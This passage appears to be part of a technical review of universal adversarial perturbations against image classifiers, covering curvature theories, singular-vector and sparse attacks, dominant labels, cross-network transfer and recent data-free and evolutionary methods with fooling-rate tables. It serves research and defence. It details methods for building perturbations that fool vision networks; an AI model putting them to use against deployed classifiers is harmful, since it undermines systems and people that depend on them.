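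The researchers tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network they trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour pictures in ten classes. For each of 100 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and measured the curvature there. They then averaged the results and built the subspace from the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary also curved positively on average along these directions, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

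Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, about the same rate as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images to reach it. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. By the √d rule, with 3,072 dimensions, their length is about 11 times the distance to the boundary. Random vectors from a subspace built from normals, as in the flat model, fooled the network less often. This is the best evidence that curvature matters, because both subspaces came from the same network and only the rule for choosing directions differed.

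The result also explains why a network has many nearly orthogonal universal perturbations. Pairs of random vectors from the curved subspace were nearly orthogonal too, with cosines below 0.1. The same result explains why retraining against a few of these perturbations leaves the network vulnerable.

The evidence for ImageNet is less direct. Slices through CaffeNet's boundary curved strongly along a perturbation from the original algorithm and were nearly flat along random directions, although the algorithm isn't designed to find curvature. But the LeNet test of random vectors from the curved subspace hasn't been reported for an ImageNet network. The theorem also requires the boundary to stay curved out to ρ, which is many times the distance to the nearest boundary point, so measuring curvature at that point can't confirm that the requirement holds.

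### Measurements from 2026

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this account but also complicates it. The study examined ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified test images. For each image, it found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to that one, and so on for dozens of directions. It also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

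The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with the number of dimensions, so each image has a large, continuous set of directions in which the boundary is near. A single vector could therefore be a poor choice for each image and still push most images across a decision boundary, but the result doesn't show that different images share the same directions.

The curvature results are harder to reconcile with the 2017 theory. Paiton and colleagues found stronger curvature in their selected subspaces than in random ones, and they report that greater boundary curvature is associated with greater vulnerability. Every boundary point they examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others, but in ordinarily trained networks the average tended to be negative, both over the whole image space and within the selected subspaces. A boundary with negative curvature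 bends away from the image, which makes it harder to reach by moving sideways.

This doesn't refute the theory, because the theory needs positive curvature only along certain directions shared between images, and Paiton and colleagues chose directions separately for each image. They also argue that earlier curvature formulas, including those used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needed correcting. A direct test of the theory would repeat the search for a shared subspace with the corrected formula. It would also have to cover networks with non-smooth activations, such as the widely used ReLU, which Paiton and colleagues leave for future work. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so it bends only where they join.

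Adversarial training, which trains networks on perturbed images, made their boundaries flatter and farther from the images. Both changes should make a network harder to fool, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of curvature.

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that per-image perturbations lie in a low-dimensional space. They start from the Jacobian of the network's scores, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. If the scores are approximately linear near an image, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class is a multiple of the difference between two rows, so it lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes.

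For a single image, this follows from the DeepFool formula. But the rows differ between images, so the argument doesn't limit how many dimensions the perturbations for many images occupy together. Liu and colleagues measured how much a perturbation changes the singular values of an image's colour channels, and found that about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were close to zero. They measured the effect on each image separately, so this result is little evidence about directions that images share.

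### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use one of the network's hidden layers, rather than its decision boundaries, to construct a perturbation. They look for one that disturbs that layer as much as possible on many images, expecting the disturbance to spread through the later layers and change the label.

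For a small perturbation ε, the output of layer i changes by approximately Jᵢ(x)ε, where Jᵢ(x) is the Jacobian of that layer at image x. Khrulkov and Oseledets choose ε to maximize

Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)ε‖_q^q, with ‖ε‖_p fixed

This is the same as stacking the Jacobians for all the images into one tall matrix J and finding the input that J stretches most. The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. When p = q = 2, it is the ordinary first singular vector, but the paper sets p to ∞ to match the usual limit on the change to each pixel.

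For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. A method called power iteration avoids storing it, because it needs only the products of J and its transpose with a vector, which standard software for training networks can compute. With p = ∞, it works as follows:

1. Start with any perturbation ε.
2. Compute Jε, the approximate change in the hidden layer for every image.
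3. Raise the size of each entry to the power q − 1 and keep its sign. A larger q gives more weight to the largest changes.
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, which gives one number per pixel value.
5. Replace each number with its sign, +1 or −1, and return to step 2 until the perturbation stops changing.

Multiplying the final pattern by 10 gives a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 10 at every pixel.

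A small example has two pixels, q = 2 and a matrix J with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). The perturbation (1, −1) changes the hidden layer by (2, 0), whose squares sum to 4. Multiplying (2, 0) by the transpose of J gives (6, 2), and taking signs gives the new perturbation (1, 1). It changes the hidden layer by (4, 2), whose squares sum to 20. Another round gives (1, 1) again, so the iteration stops.

With 64 images and q = 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. On VGG-19, the rate peaked at about 63% with q near 5. Using 16 images gave 56%, and adding more made little difference. The original algorithm took about 10 minutes on the same hardware to reach roughly 20% with 128 images, while Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that theirs reaches about 60% in one minute with 32. Their method is more efficient when data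 is limited, but the original algorithm reached 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images.

Such a small sample can be enough only if different images make the layer sensitive to similar patterns, which agrees with the idea of shared directions. Layers near the input gave the best perturbations, so some of this sharing occurs early in the network. However, greater sensitivity in a hidden layer does not always mean that more final labels change. In VGG-19, one layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%.

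Khrulkov and Oseledets find that networks with larger singular values roughly tend to have higher fooling rates. They write that VGG-19's singular values are generally larger than VGG-16's, but VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers they tabulate for both networks, even though its best fooling rate is lower.

### The sparse version

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapt the method to change only a few pixels. After each multiplication by the transpose, they keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. They start with a larger k and reduce it gradually, because the iteration converges poorly if k drops too quickly. They compare this sparse version with the dense method on nine networks, using 256 images and changing 5% of the pixels. The table shows five of the networks, including ViT, a vision transformer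 that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Sparse, 5% of pixels | Dense, budget 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the sparse perturbation can change a selected pixel by the full range of 255, while the dense one changes each value by at most 10. Altering 2,509 values by 255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12,800 before clipping to valid brightness values, compared with 3,900 for the dense pattern. The sparse norm is much closer to the 20,000 at which random noise would work, so shared directions may contribute less to these high rates than they seem to. A test with randomly placed pixels of the same strength would help separate the effect of shared directions from that of perturbation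 size.

Kuvshinova and colleagues also report that, on four networks, changing 0.3% to 0.6% of the pixels was enough to match the dense fooling rate. These perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of roughly 3,000 to 7,400, depending on how many colour values change per pixel, so the comparison with dense perturbations is more even. A few well-chosen pixels can apparently fool a network as often as a faint pattern over the whole image, though they are far easier to see.

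Their experiments confirm that early layers are the most effective to attack, but they don't reproduce the earlier peak near q = 5. For most networks, both the dense and the sparse method worked better with small values of q, and all the best sparse perturbations used q = 1. The earlier peak may therefore be peculiar to VGG-19.

### Why do perturbations transfer between networks?

The geometric account describes what universal perturbations exploit, but it does not explain why training produces decision boundaries whose normals or curved directions are shared across images. This gap matters most for cross-model transfer, where the directions must be shared across networks as well as images.

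Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the curved subspaces of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, had several directions nearly in common, far more than two random subspaces would. A fixed direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace also gave positive curvature near most of the VGG-16 images they show. They conclude that shared subspaces explain transfer. But the overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why transfer often isn't. VGG-19's perturbation works much better on GoogLeNet than GoogLeNet's does on VGG-19, even though each network is about equally vulnerable to its own.

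Khrulkov and Oseledets found that a perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, while one made for VGG-16 itself fooled it on 52%. They suggest that all such networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, so a pattern that adds false edges disrupts any of them. Their perturbations look like the images that most strongly activate edge-detecting layers, but the researchers didn't test the explanation, for instance by removing the edges from a pattern.

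*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) summarizes an older explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues: networks behave almost linearly, perturbations align with their weights, and different networks learn similar functions. The first claim conflicts with the evidence for curvature. The third would explain transfer between networks under either the linear or the curvature view, but it is an assumption about training, and measuring one network's decision boundary can't establish it.

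Universal perturbations also do not always transfer well between networks, although *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) repeats the common observation that they transfer better than per-image ones. Kuvshinova and colleagues tested dense singular-vector perturbations on 72 pairs of different networks, and the fooling rate was between 7% and 36% for 70 of them. In the other two pairs, perturbations computed for DenseNet161 and ResNet152 fooled InceptionV3 on about 90% of images, although the best dense perturbation computed for InceptionV3 itself reached only 28%. The researchers do not explain this result, but they had to crop or pad perturbations to fit networks with different input sizes, which may have affected it.

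## Why do perturbed images end up in a few classes?

Images altered by an untargeted universal perturbation tend to end up in a few classes, even though the original algorithm is designed only to change their labels and doesn't select the new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if the perturbation moved most images of class i to label j. The graph split into separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster pointed at a single class. The researchers called these classes dominant labels.

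The graph has no arrow for a class whose perturbed images scatter across labels, so it doesn't show how many images reach a dominant label. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) measured this for the original algorithm on VGG19. The most common label received 15.7% of perturbed images, and the five most common together received 35%. If the images were spread evenly across the 1,000 classes, each class would receive 0.1%.

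### Do dominant labels fill more of the image space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, argue against the region-size explanation using a perturbation for VGG16 that had a fooling rate of 97.4% and sent 90.1% of ImageNet's validation images to "brain coral". They assume that region size is the only cause and that a class's share of the labels is proportional to the size of its region, though they acknowledge that the original paper states neither assumption. If both held, "brain coral" would fill most of the space, and random noise would usually send images there too. But with random noise that changed 42.7% of the labels, 50 of the 50,000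 images were classified as "brain coral", about as many as the class contains anyway. Even without strict proportionality, this result is hard to reconcile with a large "brain coral" region close to ordinary images.

When the perturbations were computed from images of a single class, the fooling rate fell only slightly, and repeated runs mostly gave the same dominant label. Using images of a different class changed the dominant label. The size of each label's region depends only on the network, so it can't determine which label dominates.

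Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the guess on a network that recognises spoken commands. They generated a million random recordings, and the network labelled every one "silence", a class that never dominated in their attacks. This is weaker evidence, because random values at full volume produce static, which is far from any real speech. A universal perturbation moves real inputs only a short distance, so its effect depends on which classes lie near them.

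### The perturbation as signal and the image as noise

A different explanation starts from the perturbation itself. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, give a network two inputs, a and b, and then their sum, c = a + b. Each input produces a list of class scores, written Lₐ, L_b and L_c. To see which input contributes more to the result, they compare the lists using the Pearson correlation:

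r(Lₐ, L_c) = cov(Lₐ, L_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here cov is the covariance of the two lists and σ is the standard deviation of each list. The correlation is 1 if one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It uses all 1,000 scores rather than only the highest.

The measure was tested by adding together 1,000 random pairs of photographs and classifying the sums with VGG19. In 445 cases, the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 cases, the sum got a new label. The correlation is therefore good at identifying the stronger input, but only when the sum gets the label of one of the two photographs.

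Zhang and colleagues' *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) gives values for single photographs. The table shows what happened when they added different inputs to a picture of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, and classified the result with VGG19.

| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation with the image's scores | Correlation with the added input's scores | New label |
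|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | 0.88 | 0.41 | lorikeet |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Universal perturbation, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
| Per-image perturbation, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Per-image perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion |

When a universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the classifier's scores resemble its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly resemble its scores for the clean photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features in their own right and that "images behave like noise to them". By contrast, an untargeted perturbation made for a single image works only in combination with that image. The top label changes, but the scores stay close to those for the clean image and are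 unrelated to those for the perturbation alone.

According to the paper, the effect is weaker for untargeted universal perturbations. VGG19 gave "Yorkshire terrier" a probability of 6%, compared with 100% for "sea lion" in the targeted case. When AlexNet classified an image of a water tower, the correlation was 0.62 for the untargeted perturbation and 0.25 for the image.

The correlations also need a baseline. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the same water tower image, the combined image's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the noise's scores and 0.92 with the original image's. This is possible only if the scores of the noise and the original image have a correlation of at least 0.19 with each other, yet Zhang and colleagues treat that correlation as always close to zero. Some of the correlation between any two sets of scores probably comes from classes that the network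 scores high or low for almost every input. The drop in the original image's correlation, from 0.92 when noise was added to 0.25 when the perturbation was added, is therefore better evidence than the perturbation's correlation of 0.62.

### A three-class example

In a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels with no added constants, a perturbed image's scores equal the original image's scores plus the perturbation's own scores. If the perturbation alone scores 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 13 for fox, adding it to an image raises the image's scores for those classes by 1, 1 and 13.

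| Image | Scores without the perturbation | Scores with the perturbation | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2, 5) | (9, 3, 18) | cat | fox |
| B | (2, 9, 4) | (3, 10, 17) | dog | fox |
| C | (3, 16, 2) | (4, 17, 15) | dog | dog |
| D | (1, 2, 6) | (2, 3, 19) | fox | fox |

The perturbation raises the fox score by 12 more than it raises the other two scores, so every image whose top class leads "fox" by less than 12 is classified as "fox". Image C keeps its label because its top class leads "fox" by 14. For image A, the final scores correlate at 0.92 with the perturbation's scores and at 0.40 with the original image's scores. For image C, these correlations are 0.37 and 0.57.

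The supplement describes a real counterpart of image C. The researchers added an untargeted universal perturbation to a photograph of pineapples, and VGG19 still labelled it "pineapple". The final scores for the perturbed photograph had a correlation of 0.96 with those for the original. When the researchers added the original photograph to one of a jeep, VGG19 labelled the result "pineapple" too.

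Whether an image resists a perturbation depends mostly on the image. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG16, each of which left the labels of between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 images unchanged. Any two perturbations had more than 1,000 of these resistant images in common, whereas chance would give fewer than 50. On first inspection, the resistant images tended to have more edges and repetitive patterns.

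### Average scores and hidden layers

A deep network's class scores for a perturbed image aren't simply the sum of its scores for the image and for the perturbation, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured them in VGG16. They recorded the class scores for an untargeted perturbation by itself, then added it to the validation images and averaged the scores for each class. Nearly the same classes scored highest in both cases, and the average scores were roughly proportional to those for the perturbation alone.

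Averaging produces much of this match, so it is weaker evidence of dominance than it looks. In the toy classifier, each class's average score over the perturbed images is the perturbation's score for that class plus the average over the clean images. If the collection is balanced, the clean averages may be similar for all classes. The perturbed averages would then follow the perturbation's scores even if the perturbation were too weak to change any label.

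For each of 100 images, Zhang and colleagues compared every layer's activations for the original image, the perturbation alone and the perturbed image. The perturbed image's activations were closer to the original image's in the first few layers, but much closer to the perturbation's in most later layers. As the optimisation progressed, the final scores for the perturbed image became more like those for the perturbation alone, and the fooling rate rose.

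The method minimises the cosine similarity between an image's scores with and without the perturbation, and never uses the scores of the perturbation alone. The dominant label among perturbed images is a by-product of pushing the scores of many images away from their original values.

### Why do particular classes dominate?

Vadillo and colleagues studied which classes perturbed recordings end up in. Their speech network has 12 labels and classified 85.5% of the test recordings correctly. They adapted the original algorithm to sound and computed ten perturbations from 1,200 recordings, 100 per class. For nine of the ten perturbations, the most common wrong label was "left" or "unknown".

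They then prevented the algorithm from stepping towards "left". In nine of ten new runs, "unknown" became dominant. When they excluded both, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9% with no exclusions to 34.9% with one class excluded and 33.8% with two. Excluding a class therefore shifts the collapse to another class and slightly weakens the attack.

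During the first pass of the algorithm, the fooling rate rose along with the share of recordings labelled as the dominant class and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that class. The correlations between these three quantities ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Quantities that increase over the same steps will be correlated, so this doesn't show that one causes another.

A second experiment by Vadillo and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. Without using the recordings, they optimised perturbations only to maximise the network's confidence that the perturbation itself belonged to a chosen class. They made 100 of these for each of the 12 classes and added them to real speech. Of the recordings that then fooled the network, 83% to 96% got the chosen label, depending on the class. The average fooling rate was highest for "left" (32.6%), "unknown" (30.3%) and "up"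 (25.5%), and lowest for "yes" (16.9%).

Those top three are the same classes, in the same order, that became dominant as the researchers excluded one after another. The ranking doesn't predict dominance perfectly, since "stop" came fourth but never dominated. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than others, and that this sensitivity determines which class dominates. The experiment supports the link but doesn't explain the sensitivity, because the only measure of it is how well the attack on each class works.

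### Perturbations built to dominate

Ye and colleagues optimise for dominance by looking for a perturbation δ that makes the network give nearly the same scores to δ alone as to δ added to any image x. They maximise the average cosine similarity between the scores f(δ) and f(δ + x), while changing no pixel value by more than 10. On VGG19, 92.9% of perturbed images received the same label as the perturbation itself, "common iguana". With Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, the share was 30.4%.

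They also compared universal perturbations from other methods on VGG19. Two of these, GAP and NAG, train a second network to produce the perturbations.

| Method | Fooling rate | Images in the most common class | Images in the five most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 77.8% | 15.7% | 35.0% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% | 26.0% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Ye and colleagues | 97.5% | 92.9% | 95.5% |

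So a universal perturbation can be effective without sending most images to one class. The NAG figure needs some caution because the method can generate many different perturbations, and pooling their results would make any dominant label look rarer. Zhang and colleagues cite the NAG paper as an earlier report of dominant labels.

The two groups disagree about whether aiming for dominance helps. Zhang and colleagues tried almost the same objective as Ye and colleagues and reported a fooling rate of 80.2% on ResNet-152, against 90.2% for their own method. Ye and colleagues reached 94.2% on that network. The two groups used different training images and may have used different optimiser settings, so the objective may not explain the gap.

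The dominant class depends on the images as well as the network, although Ye and colleagues describe their patterns as properties of the network alone. For VGG16, it was "sock" with images from ImageNet and "church" with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With artificial images from the generator BigGAN, it was "brain coral", the same label Zhang and colleagues found. For VGG19, it was "common iguana" with both photographic collections but "spider monkey" with the artificial images.

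### A ceiling on the fooling rate

If every perturbed image ends up in one class d, the images that the network already labelled d keep their label, so the fooling rate is 1 − s, where s is the share of those images. With ten equally common labels, that is 90%. The limit hardly matters for ImageNet, where 1,000 equally common labels would put it at 99.9%.

A partial collapse also limits the fooling rate. If a share s of all images is classified as d before the perturbation and a share q after it, at least q + s − 1 of all images are in d both times, provided this number is positive. These images keep their label, so the fooling rate can't exceed 2 − q − s. With ten equally common labels and 95% of images ending up in one class, the limit is 95%.

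Ye and colleagues took VGG19, kept the layers that extract features and retrained the final layers for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The perturbation computed for the ImageNet version made the retrained network label 99.99% of the images "frog", with a fooling rate of 89.5%. Almost all of the remaining 10.5% were images that the network had labelled "frog" before they were perturbed.

The effect is smaller below the ceiling. In the speech experiments, almost none of the recordings from a dominant class changed label, and leaving them out raised the average fooling rate from 37.9% to 41.7%. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing dominant classes could make attacks more effective. But when they excluded dominant classes, the attacks became less effective, because another class became dominant each time.

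### Features or geometry?

The feature account and the geometric account overlap more than their different terms suggest. Suppose the gradients wᵢ of the class scores all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The boundary between the dominant class d and any other class i then has the normal w_d − wᵢ. The normals for two classes i and j have a cosine of 1/2 even if those classes have nothing in common, because both normals contain w_d. A perturbation along w_d raises the score of class d and moves images towards all of these boundaries. If many images are closest to a boundary with the same class, the normals of those boundaries will share a direction.

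Vadillo and colleagues found this connection in speech, where the directions shared by the boundaries led mainly to the dominant classes. They computed a separate perturbation for each of many recordings and extracted the main directions these perturbations shared, using the network's frequency features because the raw sound showed no such structure. In the journal version of the paper, they report that the first 50 directions had an average fooling rate of 56.3%, compared with 18.7% for directions derived from random noise. For 84% of the 50 directions, more than half of the misclassified recordings were classified as "left" or "unknown", compared with 32% of the noise directions.

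The accounts differ on how much the image matters. If the perturbation were the signal and the image only noise, nearly every image should get the same label. That prediction fits the results on VGG16 and VGG19 from methods that produce 90% collapse. It fits the original algorithm poorly, since fewer than half of the labels that algorithm changed on VGG19 became one of the five most common classes. With the original algorithm, the image must often influence which boundary the perturbation crosses, which is consistent with the geometric account.

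A perturbation can score highly for a class on its own without moving photographs into that class. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for "sea lion" using blank white images. VGG19 labelled the perturbation alone "sea lion", but gave that label to only 0.1% of photographs with the perturbation added. A perturbation has to be computed on varied images for its features to remain effective when it is added to new ones.

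The 2020 paper also claims that its explanation doesn't need curved decision boundaries. As evidence, its supplement reports that perturbations computed from COCO fooled GoogLeNet on 76.8% of images, compared with 77.7% for those computed from ImageNet. The original algorithm did far worse on GoogLeNet with unrelated images. These results show that a method can work without using the boundary to choose its steps. They don't show that the resulting perturbation crosses flat boundaries, because the original algorithm found a strongly curved direction on CaffeNet without searching for one.

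The two properties may occur together. Vadillo and colleagues say that Jetley, Lord and Torr showed in 2018 that a network's confidence in one particular class rises or falls along strongly curved directions.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by testing random vectors from a curved subspace, like those that fooled LeNet. They could record the network's class scores for each vector v alone, then add v to images and subtract it from them. If features in v cause the misclassifications, the scores for v and −v alone should predict the perturbed images' classes, and vectors with no clear top class should fool few images. If curvature is enough, those vectors should fool just as many images as the others and send them to a wider range of classes.

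## How strong are universal perturbations now, and what protects against them?

At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the best recent methods change an ordinary convolutional network's predicted label on more than 90% of images. The original algorithm already changed 78% to 94%, so white-box scores had little room to rise. The bigger change is that attackers now need less data. Methods that use a few hundred images, or none, match or beat the original's results with 10,000, and their perturbations transfer better to other networks.

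### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Most current methods drop the DeepFool step and train the perturbation much as one would train a network's weights. They look for the δ that solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here L is the classification loss and yᵢ is the label that the network f gives the clean image xᵢ. The attacker adds δ to a batch of images, computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ, takes a step that raises the loss, and clips δ to the budget. Each step balances all the images in the batch, whereas the original algorithm handled one image at a time. As with the original algorithm, the attacker doesn't need the correct labels.

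Some later methods make this training problem harder on purpose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, first alter each image so that the network becomes more confident in its label, then train δ to overcome that confidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, alter the network as well. Their method, DM-UAP, does the following for each batch of 125 images:

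1. Start from the network's original weights and take ten small steps that lower the loss on the clean images.
2. Keep the new weights and take ten steps that change the images themselves, lowering the loss further.
3. Take one step on δ that raises the loss for the altered network and images, then clip δ.

The weights and images may move further from the originals with each of the 20 passes through the data. A perturbation that works on many slightly different networks should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

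With 10,000 images, DM-UAP is only slightly stronger than SGA, a method that combines gradients from many small batches. Their white-box fooling rates averaged 95.9% and 95.0% over five networks. The gain is much larger with 500 images, where DM-UAP reached 83.9% on ResNet152 and plain gradient ascent only 18.9%. If plain gradient ascent also made 20 passes in batches of 125, it updated δ only 80 times, compared with 1,600 times for 10,000 images. More passes might therefore have narrowed the gap. DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes for VGG16, about five times as long as plain gradient ascent.

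### Generator networks

A generator G with weights φ turns a random vector z into a perturbation, and the attacker trains φ instead of the perturbation itself. One way to write the objective is

max over φ of the average of L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(z))), y) over images x and random vectors z

Tanh only gives values between −1 and 1, so the output never exceeds the budget. Once trained, the generator can produce many perturbations with very little computation, which is useful to a defender who wants varied examples. But an attacker who needs only one gains little from the extra network. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the generator method GAP with 10,000 images, it fooled the source network on 81.9% of images and other networks on 52.3%, averaged over five source networks. Plain gradient ascent reached 91.7% and 56.1%.

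### Attacks without training images

An attacker may have a copy of a network but none of the images it learned from. Fast Feature Fool, Mopuri and Garg's method from 2017, needs no images because it only makes the network's layers respond as strongly as possible to the perturbation. A later version of the objective adds artificial images z, such as random noise, and maximises

Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + δ)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

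where Aᵢ is the output of layer i after its activation function. The logarithm makes relative increases count, so a layer with large outputs doesn't swamp the rest. The formula contains no labels. The attacker relies on the excess activation to drown out the features of whatever photograph the perturbation is added to.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, point out that this objective ignores negative values, which the common activation function ReLU sets to zero. Suppose a convolution outputs (3, 4, −5). The positive and negative parts both have length 5. Raising the last value to −1 leaves the positive part unchanged, so the older objective doesn't improve, but the ratio of positive to negative length rises from 1 to 5. A further push could make the last value positive. The researchers therefore maximise

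Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁺(δ)‖₂ − α Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁻(δ)‖₂

where Cᵢ⁺ and Cᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of convolution i, and α sets the weight of the negative part. Each sum stops at a chosen depth. For ResNet152, they used only the first 30% of the layers for the positive part and the first 20% for the negative part. This fits the earlier finding from singular vectors that disturbing the first layers is most effective. For perturbations computed on ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, adding the negative term raised the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. On VGG16, the full method's white-box fooling rate was 94.3%, double the 47.1% of Fast Feature Fool.

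The choice of layers also affects dominant labels. With the first 80% of VGG16's layers, the network labelled the perturbation alone "theater curtain", which was also the most common label among the perturbed images. With only the last 20%, it labelled the perturbation "obelisk", but the most common label among the perturbed images was "brass".

Random noise contains nothing like the objects in photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) introduces PSP-UAP, a method that gets more varied training material from the perturbation itself. In one example, DenseNet121 labelled a whole perturbation "safe", but crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". PSP-UAP adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles parts of these crops and updates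 the perturbation to increase the network's activations on them.

The method is meant to give more weight to crops that the perturbation barely affects, but the printed loss puts the weight w inside the logarithm. Because log(w‖A‖) = log w + log‖A‖, w can't scale the gradient of the activations, so anyone reimplementing the method should compare the formula with the released code.

PSP-UAP's average white-box fooling rate over five networks was 90.0%. The method is data-free in that it doesn't optimise on any photographs, but Lee and colleagues report in their supplement that they used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose the range of transformations and the number of crops.

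### Evolutionary search

Gradient methods need the network's weights, at least for a substitute network. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, search without gradients. They keep a population of 50 patterns and score each one by

fitness(δ) = misclassification rate − λ max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

In each generation, the algorithm picks the fittest pattern from each of several small random groups, combines pairs of these patterns value by value, and replaces a few values at random. The penalty λ applies only when the norm exceeds a soft limit ε, which shrinks from 85 to 35 over the run. The final norm was about 40, so the pattern apparently still exceeded the limit slightly.

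The run lasted 64 generations, with a fresh batch of 64 images every four generations. That comes to about 1,000 images and 205,000 classifications. The researchers computed the pattern on GoogLeNet and tested it on three networks:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

The fooling rate can't be lower than the loss of accuracy, so it was at least 29%, 45% and 23% on these networks. The average squared change per value was below 50 on the 0–255 scale, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm below about 2,740. The perturbations weren't limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the gradient methods.

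The search seems to have been better at shrinking the noise than at making it more harmful. In an illustrated run, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7% between the first and last generations, though this comparison is rough because the batches changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack outperforms existing universal attacks, but they compare its results with those of only one earlier attack, which is also evolutionary.

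### Results at one budget

Raising the perturbation budget by a few brightness levels greatly increases the fooling rate. On ResNet50, the white-box fooling rate of PSP-UAP was 66.4% with a budget of 8, 77.6% with 10 and 94.9% with 16. The table therefore includes only results for an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 on ImageNet's validation set. The last column is the average fooling rate on AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, excluding the source network if it is one of the five.

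| Source network | Method | Real images used | White-box fooling rate | Cross-model fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | DM-UAP | 10,000 | 98.4% | 62.7% |
| VGG16 | DM-UAP | 500 | 96.8% | 57.1% |
| VGG16 | TRM-UAP | none | 94.3% | 63.1% |
| VGG16 | PSP-UAP | none | 96.3% | 70.5% |
| ResNet152 | DM-UAP | 10,000 | 92.9% | 68.5% |
| ResNet152 | DM-UAP | 500 | 83.9% | 66.0% |
| ResNet152 | TRM-UAP | none | 67.5% | 65.4% |
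| ResNet152 | PSP-UAP | none | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GoogLeNet | DM-UAP | 10,000 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | DM-UAP | 500 | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| GoogLeNet | TRM-UAP | none | 85.3% | 69.6% |
| GoogLeNet | PSP-UAP | none | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | none | 86.6% | 59.5% |
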